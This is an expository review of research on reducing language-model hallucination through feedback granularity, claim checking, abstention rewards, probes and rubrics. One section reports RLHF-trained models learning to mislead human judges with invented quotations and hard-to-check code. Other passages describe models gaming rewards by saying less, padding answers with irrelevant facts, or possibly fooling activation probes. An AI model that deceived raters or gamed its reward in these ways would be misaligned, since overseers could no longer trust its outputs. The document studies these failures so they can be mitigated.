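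Longer answers were more faithful in this experiment. When the researchers reduced the weight on relevance, average length rose by almost half and the share of accepted sentences rose from 76% to 86%. This happened because the model used more material from the passages, which a model answering from memory can't do.

### Why a mark teaches more than a comparison

A single reward for a whole answer penalizes its true sentences along with the false one. If a rater instead judges each sentence in a ten-sentence biography and marks the one with an invented date, training can penalize that sentence and reward the other nine.

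A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the invented date lowers an answer's score by 1 point, while unrelated differences make scores vary with a standard deviation of 3. With n answers that contain the date and n that don't, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$3\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

n has to be 72 for the 1-point effect to be twice as large as this error. Training would therefore need about 144 scored answers to get the information that a single mark could provide directly. The numbers are invented, but longer answers generally contain more unrelated variation, so the advantage of marks should grow with length.

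Marking errors is also easier for workers than comparing answers. Wu and colleagues found that workers agreed more about each kind of error than about which answer was better. But workers rarely marked exactly the same words, which is why the factuality model judges whole sentences. The preference model trained on comparisons predicted workers' choices with only 57.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The model for missing information, which also compared pairs of answers, reached 70.9%.

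However, marks don't help with errors that nobody notices, because the reward model then learns from a false sentence labeled "no error".

### Correcting descriptions of images

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people correct the false parts of an answer instead of only marking them. Their model, Muffin, answers questions about images and often describes things that aren't there. Annotators corrected about 1,400 of its answers, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. The most common errors concerned objects (41%), positions (20%) and numbers (17%).

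Each correction produces a pair of answers that are identical except for the false parts. This works well with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to increase

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{corrected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{corrected})} - \log\frac{\pi(\text{original})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{original})}$$

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer and π_ref is the probability under the starting model. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum with one term per word. The words before the first correction are the same in both answers, so their terms cancel exactly. Later words follow slightly different text, so their terms cancel only approximately. Most of the training signal therefore falls on the correction. With two independently written answers, little cancels, and the model also learns from accidental differences in wording.

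Yu and colleagues added a variant of DPO that gives corrected words five times the weight of other words. If a correction changes 3 of 64 words, those 3 words make up 5% of the total weight in ordinary DPO and 20% in this variant.

The researchers also trained the model on VQAv2, an existing dataset of short human-written answers about images. Annotators then checked 146 answers from each version for hallucinations. The table shows the share of answers with each kind of error.

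| Kind of hallucination | Original Muffin | VQAv2 only | VQAv2 and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 74.7% | 65.1% | 55.5% |
| Objects | 33.6% | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Positions | 16.4% | 17.1% | 7.5% |
| Numbers | 26.0% | 17.1% | 14.4% |

Training on VQAv2 without any corrections produced half of the overall improvement. It didn't help with objects or positions, so the improvement there seems to come from the corrections. The paper's headline figure, a 34.8% reduction in hallucinations, covers only objects. The overall reduction was about 26%, and more than half of the answers still contained a hallucination.

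With 146 answers, each overall rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Ordinary DPO gave an overall rate of 57.5%, so there is little evidence that the extra weight on corrected words helped.

The model did not become noticeably less useful. Its informativeness score on one test rose from 33.4 to 40.0, while its detailed description score on another fell from 79.7 to 75.3.

Yu and colleagues also trained on 2,200 comparisons from *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), in which crowd workers chose the better of two responses about an image. About 200 corrections reduced hallucinations as much as all 2,200 comparisons. This result probably overstates the advantage of corrections, because annotators had corrected Muffin's own mistakes, while the comparisons came from a different project. When the researchers used the corrections to Muffin's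 responses to train another model, LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. Corrections seem to work best on the model that made the mistakes, so developers may have to collect new ones for each new model.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human preferences can make a model's errors harder to catch without making its answers more accurate. For each question about a long passage, the model had to choose between one right answer and one tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already established which answers were right.

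The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, separately with two preference models. The task-specific one had learned from verdicts that human judges gave, without a time limit, on arguments about such questions. The general one had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.

Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers from before and after training. The judges had three minutes per answer and saw the question, the passage, both options and the model's argument. They didn't know which version of the model had written the argument. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

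In a parallel experiment, ten students had ten minutes to check programs written by DeepSeek-Coder-7B. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a preference model, so they imitated one by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Measure | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
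|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Human verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, judges ended up doing worse than chance. The last row uses only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

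Under the +1, 0, −1 scoring scheme used earlier, a wrong answer would have earned an average of 0.41 − 0.59 = −0.18 from these judges before training with the task-specific reward, and 0.65 − 0.35 = +0.30 after it. A developer who used the same people to score the next round of training would therefore, on average, reward wrong answers more than abstentions.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the results. The judges used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and more than 70% of them made more errors on the trained one. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them.

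### How the arguments changed

The model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented before training was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On one question about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the untrained version gave a general argument for the wrong answer. The trained version added made-up quotations with economic statistics, and a judge cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

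The trained model also selected real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments became more consistent, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test a student wrote.

This experiment measures whether people accept wrong answers. The results suggest that fabrications became harder to notice, but they don't establish that RLHF made them more frequent, because Wen and colleagues didn't report how many false claims the arguments contained before and after training.

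To test whether reinforcement learning itself was responsible, the researchers repeated the training with a reward for true correctness. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, the arguments were generally unconvincing, and many judges said they were unsure. The flaws in the reward therefore seem to have caused most of the damage.

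### How far the result extends

The judges had three minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which takes around 15 minutes at 250 words a minute. Judges with more time might have caught more of the invented quotations, so an audit with a 15-minute limit could have given a much less alarming result. Still, many users spend less than three minutes checking an answer.

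The three-minute limit applied only to the final evaluation. The task-specific preference model was trained on verdicts from people without a time limit, and using it in training still made wrong answers more convincing. Giving raters more time is therefore not enough if the preference model can't capture what they found.

The training setup may explain why it couldn't. The paper's summary of the data lists the question, the answer options and the model's argument as inputs to the task-specific preference model, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the preference model could not have distinguished real quotations from invented ones. The language model's inputs don't include the passage either, so it would have had to make claims about the text without access to it. These conditions strongly favor training a model to be persuasive without being accurate, and the results might be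 quite different for a model that can read its sources.

The models were also small, and current ones are far more capable. Greater capability could reduce the problem, because a capable model can more often earn approval by being right, but it could also make the remaining errors more persuasive. Wen and colleagues didn't test larger models, so their data don't show which effect is stronger.

The amount of training could also matter. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, training a language model to score higher on an imperfect reward model typically improves true quality at first and then makes it worse. A developer could try to stop before that point, but finding it requires a better measure of quality than the reward. Wen and colleagues warn that inspecting a few answers may not be enough, because developers can be misled in the same way as their raters.

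### Helping raters find errors

If raters approve false claims because checking takes too long, software could do some of the checking. Wen and colleagues suggest splitting a task into smaller parts, generating tests for a program, having a model criticize the answer, or having two models argue opposite sides. They point out that most studies haven't tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors, where raters need the most help.

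The evidence on debate is mixed. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that a two-turn debate didn't help people answer hard reading questions, but Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

An assistant that catches only half of the errors human judges miss could still make abstaining a better choice than giving a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues' judges caught 35% of wrong answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward. If they had such an assistant and always accepted its advice, they would catch about 67%, and the average reward for a wrong answer would fall from +0.30 to −0.35. This assumes that the assistant's detection rate stays the same, but a model trained on assisted verdicts could learn to produce errors that both the assistant and the rater miss.

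Raters can also rely too much on an assistant. In Cecil and Freedman's study, for example, comments from GPT-5 and earlier readers changed some of the doctors' verdicts. Such changes help if the comments are right, but they make the labels less independent of the model that commented.

To train GPT-4, OpenAI used the model itself to help create preference data. GPT-4 listed the hallucinations in an answer, then checked whether a new response still contained any. If it found none, the developers added the original and new responses to the preference data as a pair. Otherwise they repeated the process up to five times. OpenAI reported accuracy of around 60% on factual tests such as TruthfulQA, compared with 30% for an earlier version. The models differed in other ways too, so these pairs may account for only part of the gain. A model also can't learn from them to avoid errors that GPT-4 failed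 to list.

### Which conditions matter

The experiments differ in what raters provided and in whether the evidence was available during training.

| Experiment | What people provided | Evidence available during training | Result of that training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, reinforcement learning stage | Rankings of whole answers | Source text in the prompt | More invented content, but better TruthfulQA results |
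| Wu and colleagues, comparisons | Choices between whole answers | Passages | Somewhat fewer unsupported sentences |
| Wu and colleagues, marks | Errors marked within answers | Passages | Fewer unsupported sentences still |
| Yu and colleagues | Corrected phrases | Image | Fewer hallucinations |
| Wen and colleagues | Verdicts on or choices between whole answers | Apparently no passage | Wrong answers more convincing, little change in correctness |

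The best evidence concerns the unit of feedback, because Wu and colleagues varied it while keeping the questions, the pool of workers and the time per question the same. Marks produced about twice as much improvement as comparisons, at least as measured by the factuality reward model.

Access to sources probably matters even more, although this conclusion comes from comparing very different experiments. Workers who marked sentences had the relevant passages, and annotators who corrected image descriptions could see the image. In both cases the evidence was also available during training. Access alone does not seem to be enough, however. In the InstructGPT experiments, the source text was in the prompt, but invented content still rose while labelers were putting helpfulness first.

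None of these experiments compared otherwise identical models trained on hurried and unhurried feedback, or on amateur and expert feedback. Wen and colleagues' judges had relevant experience, but wrong answers still misled them. Expertise might help more when raters judge a claim from memory, but even an expert may miss an error in the year of Marie Curie's wedding without looking it up.

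## Training experiments with automatic claim checking

Developers first used claim checkers to prepare training data. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a model write several answers to each question, scored them automatically, and paired better-scoring answers with worse ones for direct preference optimization (DPO). Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) built similar pairs in *FLAME*. They also found that ordinary alignment training, which uses imitation and preference stages to turn a text predictor into a chatbot, often makes a model state more false claims. Imitating human-written answers encourages a model to state things it never learned, and preference rewards favor long, detailed answers.

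A model can get a higher factuality score simply by making fewer claims. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) applied Tian and colleagues' method to Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. The original model's biographies averaged 17.6 correct facts and 12.5 incorrect ones. An imitation-based version of the method raised the factuality score from 0.49 to 0.54, but cut the averages to 5.7 correct facts and 4.0 incorrect ones. The DPO version hardly changed either average.

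Wen, Lou and colleagues' own method had the model check its claims against reference documents. It rewarded each claim separately instead of the whole answer, with extra credit for informative claims. Incorrect facts in biographies fell only to 11.0, while correct ones were almost unchanged at 17.3. On questions like those used in training, correct facts per answer rose from 4.6 to 6.2 and incorrect ones fell from 2.4 to 2.1.

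### A reward for long answers

A drawback of pairs prepared in advance is that the model learns only from answers it wrote before training. In a loop like GRPO, it learns from its current answers, so the checker has to be fast enough to score them during training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B this way in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which Meta first released in August 2025. Their checker, VeriScore, relies on web searches. They had another model write 7,000 fact-seeking questions. On 3,000 of these, Llama learned to reason before answering by imitating the most accurate of its ten attempts at each. They used the rest for GRPO.

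A model rewarded only for precision, the share of its claims that the search results support, can raise its score by saying less. Stating one fact correctly is much easier than stating fifty, and either answer could have perfect precision. Adding a reward for the number of supported claims lets the model raise its score with correct facts that don't answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of the model replied that he was an immigration attorney about whom few details were available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

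Chen and colleagues therefore combined three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{answer beats the original model's}]$$

F is the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims. The last term is μ if a language model prefers the new answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Suppose one answer about Wildes makes 5 claims, all supported. A detailed answer makes 40 claims about him, of which 32 are supported. A third makes 40 claims about immigration law, of which 35 are supported. If only the detailed answer about Wildes wins the comparison, the rewards (using natural logarithms) are:

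| λ | μ | Terse answer | Detailed answer | Irrelevant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.23 | 1.21 |

Only the relevance term ranks the useful answer first. It's a fairly weak safeguard, because a bonus of 0.1 offsets about 10 percentage points of precision. If 38 of the 40 claims about immigration law were supported, the irrelevant answer would again score highest in every row.

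### Results with and without the relevance term

Chen and colleagues tested each combination on six sets of questions that require long answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
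| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper's main model was trained on precision and relevance, with the detail term switched off. Its share of unsupported claims fell from 55.0% to 31.9%, and it made 23% more supported claims. The extra detail therefore didn't come from a reward for detail.

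The reward for precision alone also did not make answers shorter in this comparison. One reason may be that the formula adds 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This penalizes very short answers, since a single true claim scores only 0.5, while 20 true claims score 0.95. But the falling win rate does show the effect of the second loophole. When precision and detail were the only rewards, the model had the highest precision of all and made more supported claims than with precision alone, yet GPT-4o preferred its answers least often.

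The paper also compares this training with DPO, which reached almost the same precision (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%. The DPO pairs were chosen for precision, without a relevance test, and GRPO with precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%. About two-thirds of the gap in win rates therefore seems to come from the relevance term rather than from scoring answers during training.

In one example from the paper, the original Llama answered a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York with an exact founding date and a founder, both wrong, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model gave 1736 as the founding year, named no founder, and left out the number of emergency visits, which the original had invented. It also added the hospital's address. But much of its answer consisted of remarks that are hard to get wrong, such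 as that the hospital had adapted to the city's needs.

These results depend on VeriScore for both training and testing, although the two versions ran on different language models. In the audit by Zheng and colleagues, VeriScore accepted half of the claims people had marked as unsupported, so a model could improve its score partly by making the kinds of false claims that VeriScore misses. Because of the cost, Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers.

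Speed was the other obstacle, because the original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer. Checking four answers to each of 4,000 questions, or 16,000 answers, would take 22 days one at a time. Chen and colleagues ran the claim extraction, searches and verdicts in parallel, which cut the average to under five seconds per answer, or about 22 hours for all 16,000. Running the checker's language model alone took 32 high-end processors, as many as they used to update the model being trained.

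### Reasoning training as a cause of hallucination

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer, and developers usually train them with a right-or-wrong reward for the final answer. Some early reasoning models hallucinated more than the models they were built from. In Chen and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B had 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B.

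Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found the same pattern on three sets of short questions. On TruthfulQA, for instance, 53.0% of DeepSeek-V3's answers were true and 45.2% of DeepSeek-R1's. They offer three explanations, all based on a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else:

- **Noisy updates.** If the model is right with probability p, the variance of an update divided by its squared average is (1−p)/p. This is 1 when p is 0.5 and 99 when p is 0.01, so on hard questions the model mostly learns nothing and occasionally makes a big jump.
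- **Pressure to vary.** To find rare right answers, the model has to keep trying different ones, most of them false.
- **Dead ends.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer always gets 0, so nothing pushes it to change.

The first and third explanations account for why training might fail to correct a false belief, but not why hallucination would increase. A simpler explanation is that guessing is never worse than abstaining under this reward.

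The evidence is also more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. Several of the worst results come from small models that were trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, without reinforcement learning of their own. One of them was right 11.6% of the time on a test of picking the correct answer from two options. Random guessing would score 50%, so something other than false beliefs probably contributed, perhaps trouble with the answer format.

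Li and Ng check the reasoning as well as the answer. For 2,000 questions with supporting Wikipedia passages, an automatic checker gave each sentence of reasoning +1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it, and 0 otherwise. Training then encouraged supported sentences and discouraged contradicted ones, whether or not the final answer was right. Combined with training on 8,000 mathematics problems, this method raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of true answers on TruthfulQA from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its score on a mathematics test from 65.2% to 89.5%. Rewarding reasoning therefore doesn't have to make a model less truthful, at least for a small model when there is evidence to check its reasoning against.

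### Giving abstention its own score

Scoring abstentions separately from wrong answers can also fix a right-or-wrong reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward that also gave −1 for abstentions. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, with and without documents from a search.

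| Reward | Documents | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right or wrong | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Abstention scored 0 | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| No further training | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Right or wrong | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Abstention scored 0 | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without documents, the right-or-wrong reward made the model stop abstaining and raised the share of wrong answers by 10.2 percentage points and the share of right answers by only 4.6. This supports the simpler explanation for the rise in hallucination after reasoning training.

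Scoring abstention at 0 cut wrong answers by more than half in both settings. With documents, the model trained this way gave 28.9 points fewer wrong answers than the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward, but also 7.8 points fewer right ones. On balance, about one in five of the answers it withheld would have been right. Withholding them is still sensible when a wrong answer is as harmful as a right answer is useful.

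Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining. If it is a, answering pays when p − (1−p) > a, so the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds (1+a)/2. These are the results on CRAG with documents:

| Score for abstaining | Answer if chance of being right exceeds | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
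| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The models withheld more answers as the score rose, as the threshold rule predicts. Raising the score from 0 to 0.5 should make a model withhold answers that are 50% to 75% likely to be right. The model withheld another 9.7% of answers, and the drop in right answers implies that about 63% of them would have been right. This fits the prediction well, though it could be luck. Raising the score from −0.5 to 0 should have withheld answers with a 25% to 50% chance of being right, but the results imply that only 13% of the withheld answers would have been right. Still, training on a fixed threshold seems to work much better than stating one in the prompt, which had little effect on Moon's small models.

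The paper recommends a score of 0 for abstaining because the model trained with that score did best on "truthfulness", defined as right answers minus wrong ones. But this measure also scores abstentions at 0, so it favors that model. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would come first, with 51.6 points to 49.2. The best score for abstaining depends on how much an error harms the user, which an experiment can't determine.

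The reward also needs a checker that recognizes correct answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and gave no correct answers. Such a rule can reject a correct answer because of its wording, and then almost any answer is marked wrong.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Peking University and Xiaomi used a milder scheme in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. A right answer scored 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so refusing has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is below 10%. With this small bonus, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, and its right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On the harder SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 70.6%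 to 13.0%, but right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%. In another model's training, wrong answers dropped quickly within the first 40 steps, before right answers began to rise, which suggests that learning to refuse is much easier than learning to be right.

However, refusal can depend on the prompt. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues instructed the model in half of the training prompts to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they left this instruction out of all the test prompts, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions. A developer who dropped such an instruction after training could therefore lose the benefit.

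### Checking against what the model already knows

Web search is slow, and some researchers have tried to do without it during training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method from the Chinese company Baidu called KLCF. It does the checking in advance:

1. The original model answers each question eight times.
2. Software splits the answers into claims and checks each one against Wikipedia.
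3. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivial ones, become a checklist for that question.
4. A small "truthfulness" model learns from the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a new claim is true.

During training, an answer earns reward for covering the checklist without contradicting it, and for making claims that the truthfulness model scores as likely to be true. The checklist is in effect a rubric of presence criteria, drawn from statements the language model has already generated.

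The weights on these two parts control how much the model writes. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, trained from the version that had only learned to predict text. Coverage and precision are measured on long questions based on Wikipedia, and the win rate is against the original model on another test.

| Reward | FActScore | Coverage | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.8% | 66% | 44% | – |
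| Checklist only | 48.8% | 68% | 42% | 95% |
| Half checklist, half truthfulness | 61.2% | 68% | 55% | 95% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 37% | 72% | 37% |

Training for truthfulness alone gives the most accurate model, but it covers little more than half as much as the original. Training with the checklist alone maintains coverage but does not improve precision. Using both improves precision by 11.7 points without reducing coverage.

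These improvements look larger because the starting model scored low. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the ordinary chat version of the same model, already had a FActScore of 61.1%. When Li and colleagues applied a version of their method to it, its score rose only to 65.0%. On another test, its precision rose by 2 points while its coverage rose from 41% to 69%. So for a model that had already been through alignment training, the main benefit was that its answers included more of the information it had learned.

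A check takes about 2 seconds when everything runs in parallel, compared with about 11 for VeriScore, and requires no searches. But the method can't teach a model new facts, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it could reinforce the original model's mistakes. The Wikipedia check should catch many of those mistakes. It can't catch a false claim that the original model never made in its eight attempts, so the truthfulness model has to judge that claim without evidence.

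### Reading the model's activations

The check that needs the least compute so far uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about the text from these numbers. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire trained probes to detect hallucinations in answers from Google's Gemma-3-12B. The probes learned from claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had labeled using web search.

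In a test with known claims, the probe ranked a hallucination above a supported claim 94% of the time. This is evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov's view that a language model has no representation of what it knows. Goodfire's plain-language account of the work, *Features as Rewards*, suggests why a model might not use such information. For example, the model may be unsure whether the task calls for facts, since writing fiction requires making things up.

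When a probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, retract or correct it, and other probes scored the result. The reward was those scores multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of it requires the probes to keep running after training. The reduction has three parts:

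| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less on its own | 10 |
| Inserted corrections improve the text that follows | 35 |
| Corrections resolve individual false claims | 13 |

The full figure also depends on generating 32 corrections for each flagged claim and picking the best. Using the trained model by itself gives only the 10%. Inserting corrections helps even without training. Goodfire found that the original model's own corrections, inserted where the probes indicated, reduced hallucinations in the following text by about 25%.

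The 10% reduction is small partly because the reward applied only to the corrections, so nothing directly penalized the model for making a false claim in the first place. But the model made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), which is unusual among these experiments.

In actual use, the probes caught only 56% of hallucinations, and 15% of their alarms were false. The probes were trained on Gemini's labels, and Gemini graded the final results, so the evaluation would miss any errors the probes and Gemini share.

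A model trained against a probe might also learn to produce activations that fool the probe. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so that changes to the trained model's activations could not affect the score. The trained model could still have found wording that misled the probes. The researchers saw no sign of this, but they caution that it might happen with longer training. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) takes the same precaution in a system that answers from retrieved documents. Its frozen scorer reads the size (norm) of the signals from the model's attention heads, the components that relate pieces of text to each other.

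### What a claim-checking reward leaves out

Claim checking mainly teaches a model to avoid statements that the checker can't confirm. These include invented dates, names and figures, but also true ones that are missing from the evidence.

How much useful information this removes depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. For long answers, Wang and colleagues gave credit only if every claim was supported, with small deductions for bad formatting and thin content. Multiplying the number of claims by the share that were correct gives the following averages for Qwen3-4B:

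| Test | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact, general questions | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

On biographies, where most of the model's claims were false before training, the training had almost no downside. On the other two tests, where most claims were already true, the model lost about three correct claims for every incorrect one it avoided. That loss may be acceptable in medical advice but not in a history lesson, and the reward does not account for the difference.

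Refusals can make the results look better than they are. Wang and colleagues counted an answer with no claims as correct, and by that measure the share of fully correct responses to biography questions rose from 5% to 44%. But the trained model refused about 30% of these questions, so only about 14% of its responses were biographies without an error.

A claim checker also scores only the statements it extracts as claims. VeriScore leaves out opinions and advice, so bad advice doesn't lower the score as long as the facts around it are right. Fact checking can't detect when an answer omits something the user needed to know, because it tests only the statements the answer contains.

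## Training experiments with rubrics

Rubrics can reward coverage, which claim checking alone does not. But they can also reward adding claims that are probably false, as the earlier calculation showed. Training experiments have found both effects.

### Combining support with coverage

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *From Refuse to Richness*. They trained two small open models with GRPO on 4,000 prompts. Half of the prompts came with a document to answer from, and the rest were ordinary chatbot questions. For each model, the training runs differed only in the reward. Some of the researchers had designed the earlier all-or-nothing reward, which made Qwen3-4B leave out many correct claims.

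GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each listed the points that a full answer to a prompt should cover. A third model merged the lists and marked every point as required or optional. If an answer covers r of R required points and o of O optional ones, its coverage score is

$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\,\dfrac{r}{R} & \text{if } r < R \\[2mm] 0.8 + 0.2\,\dfrac{o}{O} & \text{if } r = R \end{cases}$$

An answer with six of eight required points scores 0.6, whatever optional points it includes. An answer with all eight and half of the optional points scores 0.9. If the rubric has no optional points, an answer with every required point scores 0.8.

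The second term, G, is 1 if the grader finds every factual sentence supported and 0 otherwise. The grader looks for support in the document if there is one and relies on general knowledge if not, so G covers both faithfulness and factual correctness. Two smaller terms, F and P, come from Chen and colleagues' reward. F is the number of supported sentences, and P is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model.

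The table shows the share of answers with no unsupported sentence ("supported") and the average coverage, both averaged over four tests.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: supported | Qwen3-4B: coverage | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: supported | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.4% | 45.9% | 20.6% | 36.4% |
| G | 41.2% | 33.4% | 49.6% | 22.3% |
| G + 0.1 log(1+F) + 0.1P | 30.8% | 41.8% | 51.2% | 16.3% |
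| C | 9.7% | 54.6% | 14.9% | 52.8% |
| 0.5G + 0.5C | 25.8% | 48.0% | 49.9% | 45.7% |
| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1P | 27.3% | 49.9% | 38.2% | 46.1% |

(Judging by its results for each test, the paper's summary table swaps the DeepSeek model's rows for the first two rewards, so they appear here in corrected order. The same results give averages of 45% and 44% for the last reward, instead of 38.2% and 46.1%.)

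Rewarding support alone made answers better supported but reduced their coverage, while rewarding the rubric alone had the opposite effect. Both combinations of the two rewards improved support and coverage over the original models. The equal mixture did best on the DeepSeek model, where it raised the share of supported answers as much as rewarding support alone and also increased coverage. A rubric therefore doesn't have to increase hallucination if another part of the reward penalizes unsupported claims.

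Longer answers could explain the low 9.7% for the rubric-only reward. Qwen's answers averaged 16 claims before training and 36 after training on the rubric alone. If 91% of a model's claims are supported and its errors are independent, an answer with 16 claims is fully supported 22% of the time and an answer with 36 claims only 3% of the time. Qwen's individual claims may therefore have been no less reliable than before, though readers would still encounter more unsupported ones.

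The average also overstates Qwen's loss of coverage when rewarded for support alone. In one of the four tests, the model writes biographies from memory. Coverage on that test fell from 39% to 5% or less under every reward, including the rubric alone, so the drop probably has little to do with the choice of reward. On the other three tests, rewarding support alone lowered coverage only from 48% to 43%, and the last reward in the table raised it to 65%.

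A weakness of both combined rewards is that G penalizes only the first unsupported sentence. If a rubric has eight required points, each one adds 0.04 under the last reward. Including another point in a fully supported answer risks losing 0.5, so it raises the expected reward only if the new claim has a more than 92% chance of passing. Once an answer contains an unsupported sentence, each further point adds 0.04 whether or not it is true. Before training, almost four in five of Qwen's answers contained an unsupported sentence.

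When the reward was support alone, the models also learned to raise their reward by saying less. In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a penalty for answers too short to judge. The caution also spread to tasks that don't require evidence. Qwen's win rate in creative writing fell from 20.8% to 10.8%, whereas the rubric alone raised it to 37.6% and the last reward in the table raised it to 29.2%. On CL-bench, a set of tasks scored with checklists, Qwen's score fell from 12.6% before training to 9.0% with support alone, but rose to 15.9% with the rubric alone and 13.6% with the last reward. The DeepSeek model's CL-bench score fell from 6.4% to 2.5% with support alone and rose to 9.5% with the last reward.

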